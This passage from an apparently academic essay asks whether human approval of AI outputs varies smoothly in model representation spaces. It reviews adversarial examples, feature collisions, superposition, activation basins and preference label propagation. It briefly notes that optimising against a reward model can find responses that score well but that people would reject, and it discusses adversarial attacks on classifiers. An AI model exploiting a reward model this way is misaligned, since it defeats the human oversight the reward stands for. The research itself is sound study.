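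The objection is weak for the clearest cases, where anyone can check the fact that decides the verdict. A dose of 14 grams of paracetamol is dangerous regardless of an annotator's taste, and a test can show that a program rounds wrongly. These pairs show that human evaluation changes sharply between some nearly identical texts. If a representation places such texts close together, evaluation as a function of that representation has a large Lipschitz constant there.

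These pairs cannot show how often near-duplicates get opposite evaluations in ordinary use, because researchers wrote or selected most of them for the purpose. The RM-Bench code pairs give some indication, since GPT-4o produced both answers without being told to make mistakes. Of 984 code prompts, Liu and colleagues kept the 228 (23%) that had both a correct and an incorrect answer. However, they selected the pairs by test results and did not measure how close the two answers were. To find out how common sharp changes are, researchers would have to take a random sample of a model's ordinary responses, find each one's nearest neighbours in representation space, and have people judge them all.

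## What do adversarial examples show?

Adversarial examples are made on purpose, unlike the near-duplicates in the previous section, which came from ordinary edits and mistakes. Someone searches for a change to an input that makes a model's judgement of it differ from a human's. For example, an attacker might change every pixel of a dog photograph by an amount too small to notice, so that an image classifier labels it "cat". Such searches can reach parts of a representation space that a sample of ordinary behaviour would miss. The experiments with human judges used image and speech recognition networks, so they apply to language models only by analogy.

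### Two kinds of adversarial example

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, separate two kinds of failure. Let D(x) be the classifier's label for an input x, o(x) the label that people give it, and G(x) the network's vector at a chosen layer. A perturbation-based adversarial example is an altered version x* of x for which

D(x*) ≠ D(x) and D(x*) ≠ o(x*).

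The dog photograph is the usual case. People still see a dog, but the tiny change has moved the network's vector far enough to change the label. An invariance-based adversarial example is an altered version for which

o(x*) ≠ o(x) and G(x*) = G(x).

Here the input changes enough that people see something different, but its vector stays the same. If G is an internal layer, the original and changed inputs form a feature collision. Jacobsen and colleagues also use G for the network's final scores or its label.

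One image can be an example of both failures. The altered dog photograph is a perturbation-based example relative to the original, and if it has the same vector as a real cat photograph, it is also an invariance-based example relative to the cat photograph.

### Which pairs count against smoothness?

An invariance-based example violates smoothness directly, because people evaluate two inputs differently even though the distance between their representations is zero. A perturbation-based example violates it only if the altered input lands among inputs that people judge differently. People evaluate the original and the altered version alike, and smoothness allows inputs with the same evaluation to be any distance apart, just as the correct dose stated in English may be far from the same dose stated in Finnish.

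Suppose an attacker adds a string of meaningless characters to a harmful request, and its representation moves by 5. People judge both versions harmful, so the Lipschitz ratio is 0/5 = 0. If the altered request now lies 0.1 from a harmless one, the ratio for those two is 1/0.1 = 10. If the nearest harmless request is 4 away, the ratio is only 0.25. A classifier may call the altered request harmless in either case, since its boundary can run through empty space. A successful attack shows that the classifier is wrong, but it is evidence against smoothness only if someone measures the distance and finds that the altered request is close to a harmless one.

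### Collisions in image networks

Jacobsen and colleagues produced exact collisions with an invertible network, whose input image can be recovered from its output vector. The first 1,000 coordinates of that vector are the scores for 1,000 image classes, and the rest don't affect the classification. The researchers combined the scores from one image with the remaining coordinates from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second one but had exactly the same scores as the first. The network classified images almost as well as the well-known network VGG19, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 28.7%. A gradient-based search gave approximately the same result for ResNet152, which is not invertible.

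These images have the same scores but different full output vectors, because an invertible network maps distinct images to distinct outputs. Human evaluation is therefore extremely rough as a function of the scores, but the experiment doesn't show how rough it is in the full output space.

A simpler task suggests that the ignored coordinates can contain information the scores lack. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a point in 100 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10. It reached 100% accuracy, yet they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction. A classifier trained on the ignored coordinates did not have this weakness. They attribute the weakness to standard training, which rewards scores that are sufficient to predict the label but gives no incentive to use every relevant feature. A probe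 or reward head on a language model could miss relevant features in the same way.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for collisions in internal layers and asked people to judge the results. A model metamer is an input whose activations at some stage of a network nearly match those of a natural image or sound. To make one, they started from white noise and repeatedly adjusted it to reduce the difference in activations, keeping the network fixed. They accepted a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far more closely than the activations of random pairs matched each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the original.

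People then tried to recognise the metamers. In two experiments, with 22 and 21 participants, they sorted images from ten vision networks into 16 categories. In a third, 20 participants heard sounds matched to two speech networks and chose the spoken word from 793 options. Metamers from early stages were often recognisable, but recognition fell with depth and was close to chance at the last stages of the vision networks. The networks still classified the metamers as accurately as the natural originals. Four networks trained without labels gave similar results, so the cause is not simply training on categories.

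This is strong evidence of feature collisions in those networks. We can infer little from it about how often natural inputs collide, because many late-stage metamers look or sound like noise and would not turn up in ordinary data. Recognising something is also different from approving of it, although someone who expects a helpful answer would presumably reject noise.

Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data with the labels people would give them, reduced the problem. Metamers from vision networks trained this way were more recognisable in every case, though those from late stages were still less recognisable than natural images. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this benefit.

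However, resistance to attack is a poor measure of how well a network avoids collisions. Across 26 vision networks, it correlated at 0.73 with how recognisable the networks' metamers were, but mostly because adversarially trained networks scored higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

### Altered digits and the trade-off between the two failures

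Making a classifier ignore small changes can also make it ignore changes that matter. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose pixels range in brightness from 0 to 1. The researchers' program took a digit, found a similar image of a different digit, and copied over as much of the difference as it could within a set limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

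Forty human judges each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new label. Changing about 26 pixels succeeded for 55 of 100 digits. When the program could change every pixel by up to 0.3, it succeeded for 21 of 100 digits, and with a limit of 0.4 it succeeded for 37. Of the alterations made by hand within the 0.4 limit, 88% succeeded. The judges were reliable, since all of them gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits.

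The researchers then gave classifiers the images that people had relabelled. When changes were limited to 0.3, an ordinary classifier matched the new human label 33% of the time, and one trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 never matched it. Another classifier was mathematically proven to be at least 87% accurate under any change of up to 0.4, but it matched people's labels on only 63% of the program's images and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but it assumed that such changes never alter the right label.

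The underlying problem is the choice of distance. Suppose an image of the digit 3 is at distance 5 from another image of a 3, but only at distance 3 from an image of a 5. A classifier that keeps its label constant out to distance 5 gets the other 3 right and the 5 wrong, while one that keeps it constant only out to distance 2 may get the other 3 wrong. No radius guarantees that both are labelled correctly. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if inputs with the same human label are always closer together than inputs with different labels. They prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because with such a distance a classifier could copy the label of the nearest example. Constructing a representation space in which distance always agrees with human approval poses the same difficulty.

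These results are compatible with the benefits of adversarial training for metamers because the two findings concern different spaces. Tramèr and colleagues measured distance in pixels and looked at the final label. They note that their argument does not extend to internal layers, and they cite earlier work in which robust networks less often gave different images nearly identical vectors of final scores. Adversarial training can therefore make human judgement smoother in a network's representation while making its labels too constant in pixel space.

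### Evidence that real classes are well separated

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, give the best evidence on the other side. They call a set of classes r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For labels of 0 and 1, this is the same as a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(2r). They measured the separation in four image datasets, taking the distance between two images to be the largest difference in any one pixel value:

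| Dataset | Typical size of attack | Smallest distance between classes | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

These distances are between training images. Test images were slightly further from training images of other classes. Yang and colleagues left out a few duplicate or very noisy images, such as three of the 73,257 in SVHN.

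They then prove that r-separated classes always allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust. For two classes, X⁺ and X⁻, let

f(x) = [dist(x, X⁻) − dist(x, X⁺)] / 2r,

where dist(x, X⁺) is the distance from x to the closest member of X⁺. The classifier answers "positive" when f is above zero and "negative" when it is below. If x belongs to X⁺, its distance to X⁺ is zero and its distance to X⁻ is at least 2r, so f(x) is at least 1. Moving x by some amount changes each of the two distances by at most that amount, so f is Lipschitz with constant 1/r. Any move shorter than r therefore changes f by less than 1, and the label stays the same. For example, if the positive class is the point 0 and the negative class is the point 4, then r = 2, and f falls steadily from 1 at 0, through zero at 2, to −1 at 4.

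The theorem shows that a suitable classifier exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Yang and colleagues found that the most robust training methods of the time did much worse on test images than on training images. They attribute the apparent conflict between accuracy and robustness to these training methods rather than to the data.

A bigger limitation is that the theorem is about whole classes, but the separation was measured only on samples. In MNIST, images with different labels are at least 0.737 apart. But in the study of altered digits, Tramèr and colleagues made images within 0.3 of a real digit that people labelled as a different digit. The separation among all images that people can label is therefore at most 0.3. The measured value is more than twice as large because MNIST contains no such images.

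Pixel distance also differs from distance in a representation space. Two images far apart in pixels can have nearly the same vector at a late layer, as the metamers do. To make the same measurement on approved and disapproved AI behaviour, researchers would have to choose a layer and a metric, collect several raters' labels for a large sample of responses under a stated policy, and find the closest pair with opposite labels.

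They would also have to include near-duplicates deliberately, since a random sample may contain nothing like the two paracetamol answers. If 200-token answers are represented by the average of their token vectors before the first layer, that pair alone would limit the separation to 0.01. This would be far too small to safely extend labels to unread responses that typically lie 0.2 from the nearest labelled one.

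### Superposition as an explanation

Why would a change too small to notice move a network's vector so far? Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that a major cause is the way networks store features. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "contains fur", that a network represents as a direction in its activation space. Superposition means that a network represents more features than the space has dimensions. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. If several features are active, with strengths aᵢ and directions vᵢ of length one, the network's reading of feature j is

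aⱼ + the sum over i ≠ j of aᵢ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩.

Interference is the sum of what other active features add to a feature's reading. It is usually small because few features are active at once, and the network can learn to ignore readings below a threshold. An attacker can exceed the threshold by coordinating many small changes. Suppose 100 features each overlap with the target feature by 0.1, and the attacker changes the strength of each by 0.1. Each change contributes only 0.01, but the total is 1 if all the contributions have the same sign. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 0.1. A threshold of 0.3 would stop the random changes but not the coordinated ones.

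Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. They increased superposition by making the features active less often. As superposition increased, attacks limited to 10% of the average size of an input generally did more damage, except for a dip when the network arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced superposition. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

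Their evidence from a realistic network is weaker. Nobody can measure superposition directly in ResNet18, an image classifier, so they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each activation vector using a few features. It was more accurate on robust versions of ResNet18, as we would expect if robust versions had less superposition. But they could not change the superposition in ResNet18 and observe the effect on robustness.

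Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made the account more precise. In small networks, they calculated the most effective attack from the feature directions alone and compared it with attacks found by a standard search. The cosine similarity was 0.92 to 0.97, compared with about zero for random changes. As the feature directions of different networks became more alike, the share of attacks that also worked on another network rose from 5% to 98%. Attacks on larger image classifiers also had the predicted structure. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, a more cautious claim than the one in the title of Gorton and Lewis's paper.

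Whether these attacks are evidence against smoothness depends on where they move the full vector. They raise the reading of one feature by activating many others in combinations that natural data never produce. The altered input's vector may then lie far from those of real cats even when the classifier labels it a cat, but neither study measured that distance. If it does lie far away, much adversarial vulnerability is compatible with smooth human evaluation, and a better classifier on the same space could correct it.

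### Stable regions in language models

A language model's output can also change abruptly as its activations change. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the activation vectors A and B of two prompts at the last token after the first layer. They replaced A by

A + α(B − A),

raised α from 0 to 1 in small steps, and measured how far the model's final vector moved from its original position. For prompts ending "the street was very" and "the street was in", it hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. For prompts ending "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it moved at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues infer that the activation space contains stable regions, within which the output barely changes, and that similar prompts tend to share one. *Activation plateaus* describes the same pattern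 as a sudden "phase change" partway between two inputs.

The boundaries form during training. Janiak and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts and found nearly straight lines in untrained models, with sharper jumps in models that were larger or trained for longer. Several other model families behaved similarly, but Gemma did not. Similar and dissimilar prompts differed less in larger Qwen2 models.

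These regions group prompts by what the model predicts next, which may have little to do with approval. A model might well predict the same words, "in 24 hours", after both "4 grams" and "14 grams". The two answers could then share a stable region, although one is dangerous.

Some boundaries do coincide with a difference people care about. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, examined how a block of layers stretches or compresses the space around an activation. They found that activations from natural text lie in basins, or compressed areas, separated by barriers of stretched space. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals mostly fell in one basin and those from compliant answers in another. Moving the activation of a single response token into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the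 sky is blue.

That is an abrupt change from a good response to a bad one, but the refusal result is only an illustration based on very few prompts. The push was also stronger than researchers normally use to steer a model this way, so it doesn't show that a tiny step is enough. In a larger test, on language instead of refusal, Finlayson and colleagues pushed 10,000 activations from English web text towards Chinese, choosing each push to end in the Chinese basin. The model's top choice was a non-Chinese token 6.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best push of fixed size. Basins therefore have some effect on what the model writes. The researchers expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations, such as those of the same word in slightly different contexts, which is the case that matters most for near-duplicates.

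### Random and directed changes

*Entropy-informed Decoding* tested small random changes, as mentioned earlier, and its results seem to show that language models are much smoother than this. The test used 100 prompts, 25 from each of four datasets, and compared the shift in the model's next-token probabilities with the change in the log-probability of its original continuation. The fitted slope was about 0.04, so a shift of 0.1 in the probabilities went with a change of about 0.004 in the log-probability. For 95% of the random changes, the ratio of the log-probability change to the probability shift was below about 1.5.

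The result is compatible with stable regions, because small changes to a prompt's activation will have little effect if it lies well inside a region, whatever lies beyond the boundary. The test's ratio compares two properties of the model's output, so it is not a Lipschitz constant for distance in representation space. The test also involves no human evaluation, and the 95% figure leaves out the worst cases.

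Random changes are also very unlikely to point in a dangerous direction. In a space with n dimensions, a random step of length 1 typically moves only about 1/√n along any given direction. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64. If a boundary is 0.5 away in that direction, a step straight toward it needs a length of only 0.5, but a random step would typically need a length of 32.

Measurements in language models confirm that direction matters, though less than this calculation might suggest. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations at an early layer and recorded the angle at which the output began to change substantially. They compared random directions with directions that probably correspond to features, such as the average difference in activations between prompts like "He ran home" and "She ran home". The model's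 output probabilities were up to about 70 times as sensitive to some directions as to others.

They also tested whether the model is more sensitive to single features than to mixtures of two. They summarised the answer in an exponent p. When two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture of them must be pushed further than either one alone by a factor of

2^(1/2 − 1/p),

measured by the sine of the angle. The factor is 1 when p = 2, which is roughly what they found for random directions. For the likely feature directions, the median p was 2.3, which gives a factor of about 1.05. The pattern held in six models, but a difference of 5% is modest. The true effect may be larger, because the chosen directions probably match the model's features only approximately. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that the model is correcting small errors while preserving real features, and they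 acknowledge that the stability could have other causes.

Very small steps create a separate problem, because a Lipschitz ratio measured near the limit of a computer's numerical precision mostly reflects rounding. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) found that most changes at that scale have no effect on the representation and a few cause sudden jumps. The median instability was therefore zero, but the mean was large because dividing even a small jump by a tiny step gives a huge ratio.

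Random tests are suitable for estimating the effect of accidental variation, provided that the variation resembles the random changes. They cannot show that a model is safe from someone searching for a harmful change. Training a model to maximise a reward model's score is also a directed search, though not a malicious one, and it can find responses that score well but that people would reject.

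## Can human labels be spread through representation space?

People have time to judge a few hundred of a model's responses, but developers may want labels for tens of thousands. Label propagation infers a label for each unlabelled response from nearby labelled ones in representation space. The method depends on smoothness, so it should work where neighbours deserve the same label and fail on pairs like the two paracetamol answers.

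### Averaging over neighbours

The classical version comes from Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*. Suppose the score f is 1 for a response that people rejected as harmful and 0 for one that they approved. The steps are then:

1. Link responses that are close together. Give each link a weight that falls with distance, such as w(a, b) = exp(−d(a, b)²/σ²), where σ sets how fast it falls.
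2. Fix the scores of the responses that people have labelled.
3. Replace every other score by the weighted average of its neighbours' scores, f(a) = Σ w(a, b) · f(b) / Σ w(a, b).
4. Repeat step 3 until the scores stop changing.

For example, take four responses in a chain, A–B–C–D, with links of equal weight. People rejected A and approved D, and the scores of B and C start at 0.5:

| Round | A (fixed) | B | C | D (fixed) |
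| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.688 | 0.313 | 0 |
| Limit | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

In the limit, each middle score equals the average of the scores on either side. With a cut-off of 0.5, B counts as harmful and C as harmless. B's score is also the probability that a random walk starting at B reaches A before D.

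The final scores have the lowest graph roughness R of all scores that agree with the known human labels, whether or not people's verdicts on the other responses are smooth.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of distance. When Zhu and colleagues used pixel distance to separate handwritten 1s from 2s, most scores were so close to 1 that the method labelled most images "1". The ranking of the scores was still useful, and adjusting them to match the known proportions of the two digits made the labels much more accurate. Zhu and colleagues warn that one should not "fully trust" the graph, because it is often poorly estimated and may not reflect the distinction of interest.

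### A harmful response among approved ones

Suppose an unlabelled response is harmful, but it has a link of weight 10 to an approved response and a link of weight 1 to a rejected one. Its score for harm is

f = (10 × 0 + 1 × 1) / (10 + 1) = 1/11 ≈ 0.09,

so the method labels it harmless. The distances don't have to be extreme for this to happen. With σ = 1 and the approved response 0.1 away, the weights have this ratio if the rejected response is about 1.5 away. The 14-gram answer could easily be in this position if people had labelled only the 4-gram answer and some harmful responses on other subjects.

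More unlabelled data can make the error worse. If the harmful response also has links of weight 1 to ten unlabelled paraphrases of the approved one, whose scores are near 0, its score falls to about 1/21. If a person labels the harmful response, its score is corrected, but its neighbours' scores can become less accurate. For example, a paraphrase of the correct answer with equally strong links to the correct and the wrong version would now score 0.5.

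Adjusting for the known share of harmful responses helps only if harmful responses score higher than harmless ones. A harmful response that scores 0.09 is easy to find if every harmless response scores 0.02, but not if many harmless answers about poisons score 0.3.

### One direction or local agreement

A linear probe can also spread labels. It assumes that one direction in the space separates good responses from bad ones everywhere, whereas neighbour averaging allows the boundary between them to have any shape. But the probe doesn't assume that close responses agree, as neighbour averaging does, so two very close responses can fall on opposite sides of its boundary.

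Imagine a space with two coordinates, one for the topic of a response and one for whether it contains an error:

| Response | Topic | Error | Human label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct paracetamol dose | 0 | 0 | approved |
| Wrong paracetamol dose | 0 | 0.1 | rejected |
| Correct backup script | 10 | 0 | approved |
| Faulty backup script | 10 | 0.1 | none yet |

The faulty script is at distance 0.1 from the correct script and 10 from the wrong dose, so neighbour averaging labels it acceptable. A probe that uses only the error coordinate, with a cut-off at 0.05, correctly rejects it. The Lipschitz constant here is 10, which makes copying labels between neighbours unreliable but does not prevent the probe from working.

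The probe fails in other cases. Suppose the model represents the stated dose limit along a line, and people reject 0.4 grams as too low, approve 4 grams and reject 14 grams as too high. No single cut-off on that line fits all three verdicts, but neighbour averaging can fit them if there are labelled examples in each range.

Some evidence suggests that a few directions contain much of what separates preferred from rejected behaviour. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) reports that copying a small set of middle-layer activation components from an aligned Llama 3.2 model into its base version reproduced the full effect of copying the whole activations. The experiment covered only one model family and part of one dataset, and the claim that a few directions are enough is weaker than the claim that one is.

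### Spreading 500 labels over 50,000 pairs

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) used a probe for the most direct test on language models. They gave models from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which raters had preferred, and recorded the activations. The preferred and rejected responses formed clusters that mostly overlapped but had distinct centres, even in models that had only been pretrained. Shuffling the labels made the centres coincide.

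They then trained a linear probe on 500 labelled pairs and used it to label up to 50,000 more. For each new pair, the probe scored both responses and labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. Finally, they trained the language model on these labels with ordinary methods such as DPO.

The probe's accuracy on held-out pairs depended mainly on the dataset. It was about 75% to 80% on Nectar, 60% to 63% on UltraFeedback and 57% to 62% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. GPT-4 produced the labels in Nectar and UltraFeedback, so only the HH-RLHF result tests whether the probe can predict human labels. Memorised labels probably don't explain the higher scores on Nectar, since a probe on Llama 2, which Meta released before Nectar existed, also reached 78%.

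The probe probably misses a good deal of what raters agree on. Galatolo and Beloucif suggest that it is close to the ceiling, because raters agree with each other only about 63% of the time on HH-RLHF. I think this is too generous. If each rater departs from the majority view about a quarter of the time, as estimated earlier, a perfect predictor of that view would match a single rater's label about 75% of the time. In *LEGEND*, Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on about 12,000 pairs from the harmlessness part of the data, and these models reached 69% to 75%.

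Noisy labels can still be useful in large numbers. In an equal-budget comparison on HH-RLHF, one model trained with DPO on 500 human-labelled pairs, and another trained on the pairs that the probe had labelled after learning from the same 500. Qwen 2.5 14B judged which model answered better:

| Model | Lead of probe labels (points) | Probe labels win | Tie | 500 human labels win |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
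| Qwen 3 14B | +18.4 | 47.0% | 24.4% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +11.0 | 41.2% | 28.5% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +3.4 | 33.8% | 35.8% | 30.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.4 | 38.0% | 24.4% | 37.6% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | −2.8 | 27.6% | 42.0% | 30.4% |

Spreading the labels clearly helped two models. It made almost no difference for Gemma, and the smallest model did slightly worse, which Galatolo and Beloucif attribute to its sensitivity to noise. When they gave the comparison model 1,000 human labels, the probe-labelled model still did better in four of five cases, but it did worse in all five when the comparison model had 2,500. So for most of these models, 500 labels spread by the probe were as useful as between 1,000 and 2,500 labels used directly.

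The probe-labelled models lost to models trained with DPO on 50,000 original labels in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, but beat models trained on random labels in 13 of them. With IPO, a variant of DPO designed to overfit less, probe labels did much better and often beat the original ones. These wins are weak evidence that the probe labels are good, because random labels beat probe labels in all ten IPO comparisons on Nectar and UltraFeedback.

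A bigger concern is that the judge was a language model. Galatolo and Beloucif themselves argue that language models are poor judges of preferences they were not aligned to. In their tests, models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that labelled HH-RLHF pairs directly agreed with the human labels only 47% to 51% of the time, about what guessing would give. They acknowledge the tension and had four people rate 250 pairs of responses. The raters agreed with the judge that DPO with probe labels was worse than DPO with 50,000 human labels. For Llama 3.2 3B trained with IPO, however, they preferred the probe-labelled model to the fully labelled one by 76% to 19%, whereas the judge preferred the fully labelled one by 45% to 34%. The raters did not assess the equal-budget comparison, so its win rates come entirely from the judge.

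### Why distant centres can go with poor accuracy

Galatolo and Beloucif also report that Cohen's d, the distance between the centres in units of standard deviation, was between 2.63 and 3.75 in the full activation space. Psychologists call anything above 0.8 large. If two normal distributions on a line were 2.63 standard deviations apart, a simple cut-off would classify 91% of items correctly. Yet the probe got only about 60% of HH-RLHF pairs right, and its accuracy on single responses was 5 to 15 points lower than on pairs.

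This happens because small differences add up over many coordinates. If two groups differ by 0.09 standard deviations on each of 1,000 coordinates, the distance between their centres is 0.09 × √1000 ≈ 2.8, although the groups overlap almost completely on every coordinate. *When small effect sizes become huge* (Ward, 2023) shows that such sums can reflect a real and very large difference between groups. But combining coordinates does little to help a classifier if they largely repeat one another, as a model's activations often do.

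Chance differences add up in the same way. Two groups of 250 responses drawn from the same distribution typically differ by √(2/250) ≈ 0.09 standard deviations per coordinate, which again gives a total of 2.8 over 1,000 coordinates. Galatolo and Beloucif used samples of 250 per group for another of their tests. If they calculated d this way from similar-sized samples, much of it could be noise. *Sexual Dimorphism in Language, and the Gender Shift Hypothesis of Homosexuality* cites a rule of thumb of at least 100 cases per variable for a related multivariate measure, which would mean 100,000 responses here.

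The groups probably do differ, since the other test, which compared the full distributions, was significant in eight of nine settings. But the difference is too small for easy classification. Accuracy on held-out pairs is a better guide to its size. If scores along the probe's direction are independent and normally distributed, 60% accuracy on pairs corresponds to a d of about 0.36, and 80% to about 1.2.

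Cohen's d has its usual meaning when measured along a single direction. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) describes a probe that separated Republican from Democratic members of Congress's tweets with a d of 1.94. The probe ranked a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one 93.5% of the time, close to the 91.5% that normal distributions would give at that d.

### Whose preferences does the space separate?

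Galatolo and Beloucif also used PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries that includes each rater's background. They grouped the data by location and age. In the pretrained model, preferred and rejected responses again had distinct centres. In the version trained to follow instructions and match preferences, the centres were much closer together or indistinguishable. On the standard datasets, the same kind of training had moved the centres up to 40% further apart.

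When two populations judge the same responses in the same space, one population's evaluations may therefore be much smoother than the other's. Alignment training seems to improve the match between the space and the evaluations of people whose preferences resemble the training data, and to worsen it for others. Anyone claiming that value is smooth in a model has to specify whose evaluations they mean. Someone spreading labels for an under-represented group may do better with a model's pretrained version than with its aligned one.

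Galatolo and Beloucif tried this for raters aged 18 to 24 in Africa. They trained a probe on 500 labels from the group and used it to label about 27,000 pairs from the whole dataset. In six of eight configurations, the resulting model gave answers closer to the group's preferred answers than a model trained only on the group's own labels did. They measured closeness by text-embedding similarity, which mostly reflects style and topic, so the result doesn't show that the group would have preferred the answers.

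Galatolo and Beloucif say that alignment "erases" the structure, but other work suggests that the information often survives. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, studied cultural values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa and found that alignment mostly suppresses them in the output without erasing them internally. Tam compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 84 prompts. The range of scores along a partisan direction was more than four times smaller in the aligned model, but the direction itself was still there. (Tam found the direction in the aligned model, so scores in the base model may not have exactly the same political meaning.)

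This kind of compression affects the two ways of spreading labels differently. If alignment shrinks the relevant coordinate to a quarter of its size and leaves everything else alone, a probe can compensate by making its weight on that coordinate four times larger. For neighbour averaging, opposed responses are now up to four times closer, and the Lipschitz constant can be up to four times higher. If the centres are distinct in the pretrained model but nearly coincide in the aligned one, the distinction may have been either compressed or lost. Training a probe on the aligned model and testing it on held-out pairs from the same population would help to tell which.

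Preferences also differ within a population. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) spreads labels separately for each user, so the same unlabelled response can count as good for one person and bad for another. It uses a reward score instead of distances between neighbours, but scores for different prompts may not be comparable. Suppose the better and worse responses to one prompt score 101 and 100, and those to another score 1 and 0. Both pairs are in the right order, but with a cut-off of 50, both responses to the first prompt would count as good and both responses to the second as bad. *PerSPL* therefore trains the model to keep the average score of each pair near zero. Adding unlabelled responses lowered accuracy for users in the training data by 2.9 to 6.5 points without this step, and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with it.

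A simpler method of the same kind uses one cut-off for all users. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, choose the cut-off that best separates the scores of preferred and rejected responses. With 1% of the UltraFeedback labels, their method beat strong alternatives trained on 10%. But the labels came from GPT-4 rather than people, and a single cut-off can't represent users who disagree.

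### Marking how much better a response is

An earlier method spread a different kind of label. In 2024, Feng and colleagues had pairs in which people had already marked one response as less harmful, and wanted to know by how much. They took the average difference between a model's vectors for harmless and harmful responses, and scaled it to length one to get a "safety direction" s. For a new pair with vectors h⁺ and h⁻, the margin is

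m = ⟨h⁺ − h⁻, s⟩.

If s is (1, 0), a pair whose vectors differ by (3, 4) has a margin of 3, and a pair whose vectors differ by (0.5, 6) has a margin of 0.5. The second pair is further apart overall (a distance of about 6, compared with 5), but most of that distance is unrelated to safety.

Feng and colleagues sorted the margins into ten equally full bins and trained reward models to score the two responses in a pair further apart when the pair's margin was larger. Accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points on average on each of two datasets. When they used the whole difference between the vectors instead of its projection onto s, accuracy fell in most cases, by 4 points for one model. This is modest but direct evidence that distance along a chosen direction can track human evaluation better than distance in the full space. But the direction may partly capture refusal, because the harmless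 examples that defined it were template sentences such as "I cannot answer that".

### Soft labels with uncertainty

Classical label propagation treats each human label as certain, although raters often disagree. A soft label gives the share of raters who would choose each option, such as 70% approve and 30% reject. In *Probabilistic Label Spreading*, Klees, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) collect single ratings for a small part of a dataset and spread each one separately through the neighbour graph. The estimated soft label of an item is the weighted average of all ratings that reach it. The total weight acts like a number of votes, so an item with few ratings nearby gets a wide confidence interval.

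They prove that the estimates become accurate for large datasets even as the number of ratings per item goes to zero, provided that the true soft labels are Lipschitz in the space. The proof offers little practical reassurance in many dimensions. It requires a number of ratings that grows in proportion to

n^(1 − 1/(2(d+1))) · log n

for n items in d dimensions. With d = 20, which Klees and colleagues used in their experiments, the required number as a share of the dataset begins to fall only when n exceeds about 10¹⁸. The method did better in practice than the proof suggests. With one rating for every ten items, it was more accurate than its competitors on most of the image datasets they tried, though usually by a small margin. They did not test it on text or on approval of a model's behaviour.

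The intervals can also be misleading for near-duplicates. Suppose ratings of nearby correct answers give the 14-gram answer a weight equal to 90 approvals and no rejections. The Wilson interval, one of the two kinds that Klees and colleagues use, would put the share of people who reject it between 0 and about 4%, though nearly every pharmacist would reject it. The interval is narrow because there are many ratings nearby, but they are ratings of other answers. Klees and colleagues also give a wider interval that allows for this error, but calculating it requires knowing how fast the true labels change, which is what is in doubt. They acknowledge that the method can spread wrong labels where smoothness fails.

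### Which labels should people check?

One safeguard is to send people the items whose labelled neighbours have conflicting labels. In the chain example these would be B and C, with scores of 2/3 and 1/3. Xu and colleagues also single out uncertain responses, those whose estimated probability of being preferred is too close to one half. But they discard these responses, and the items too uncertain to use in training may be the ones a person should see.

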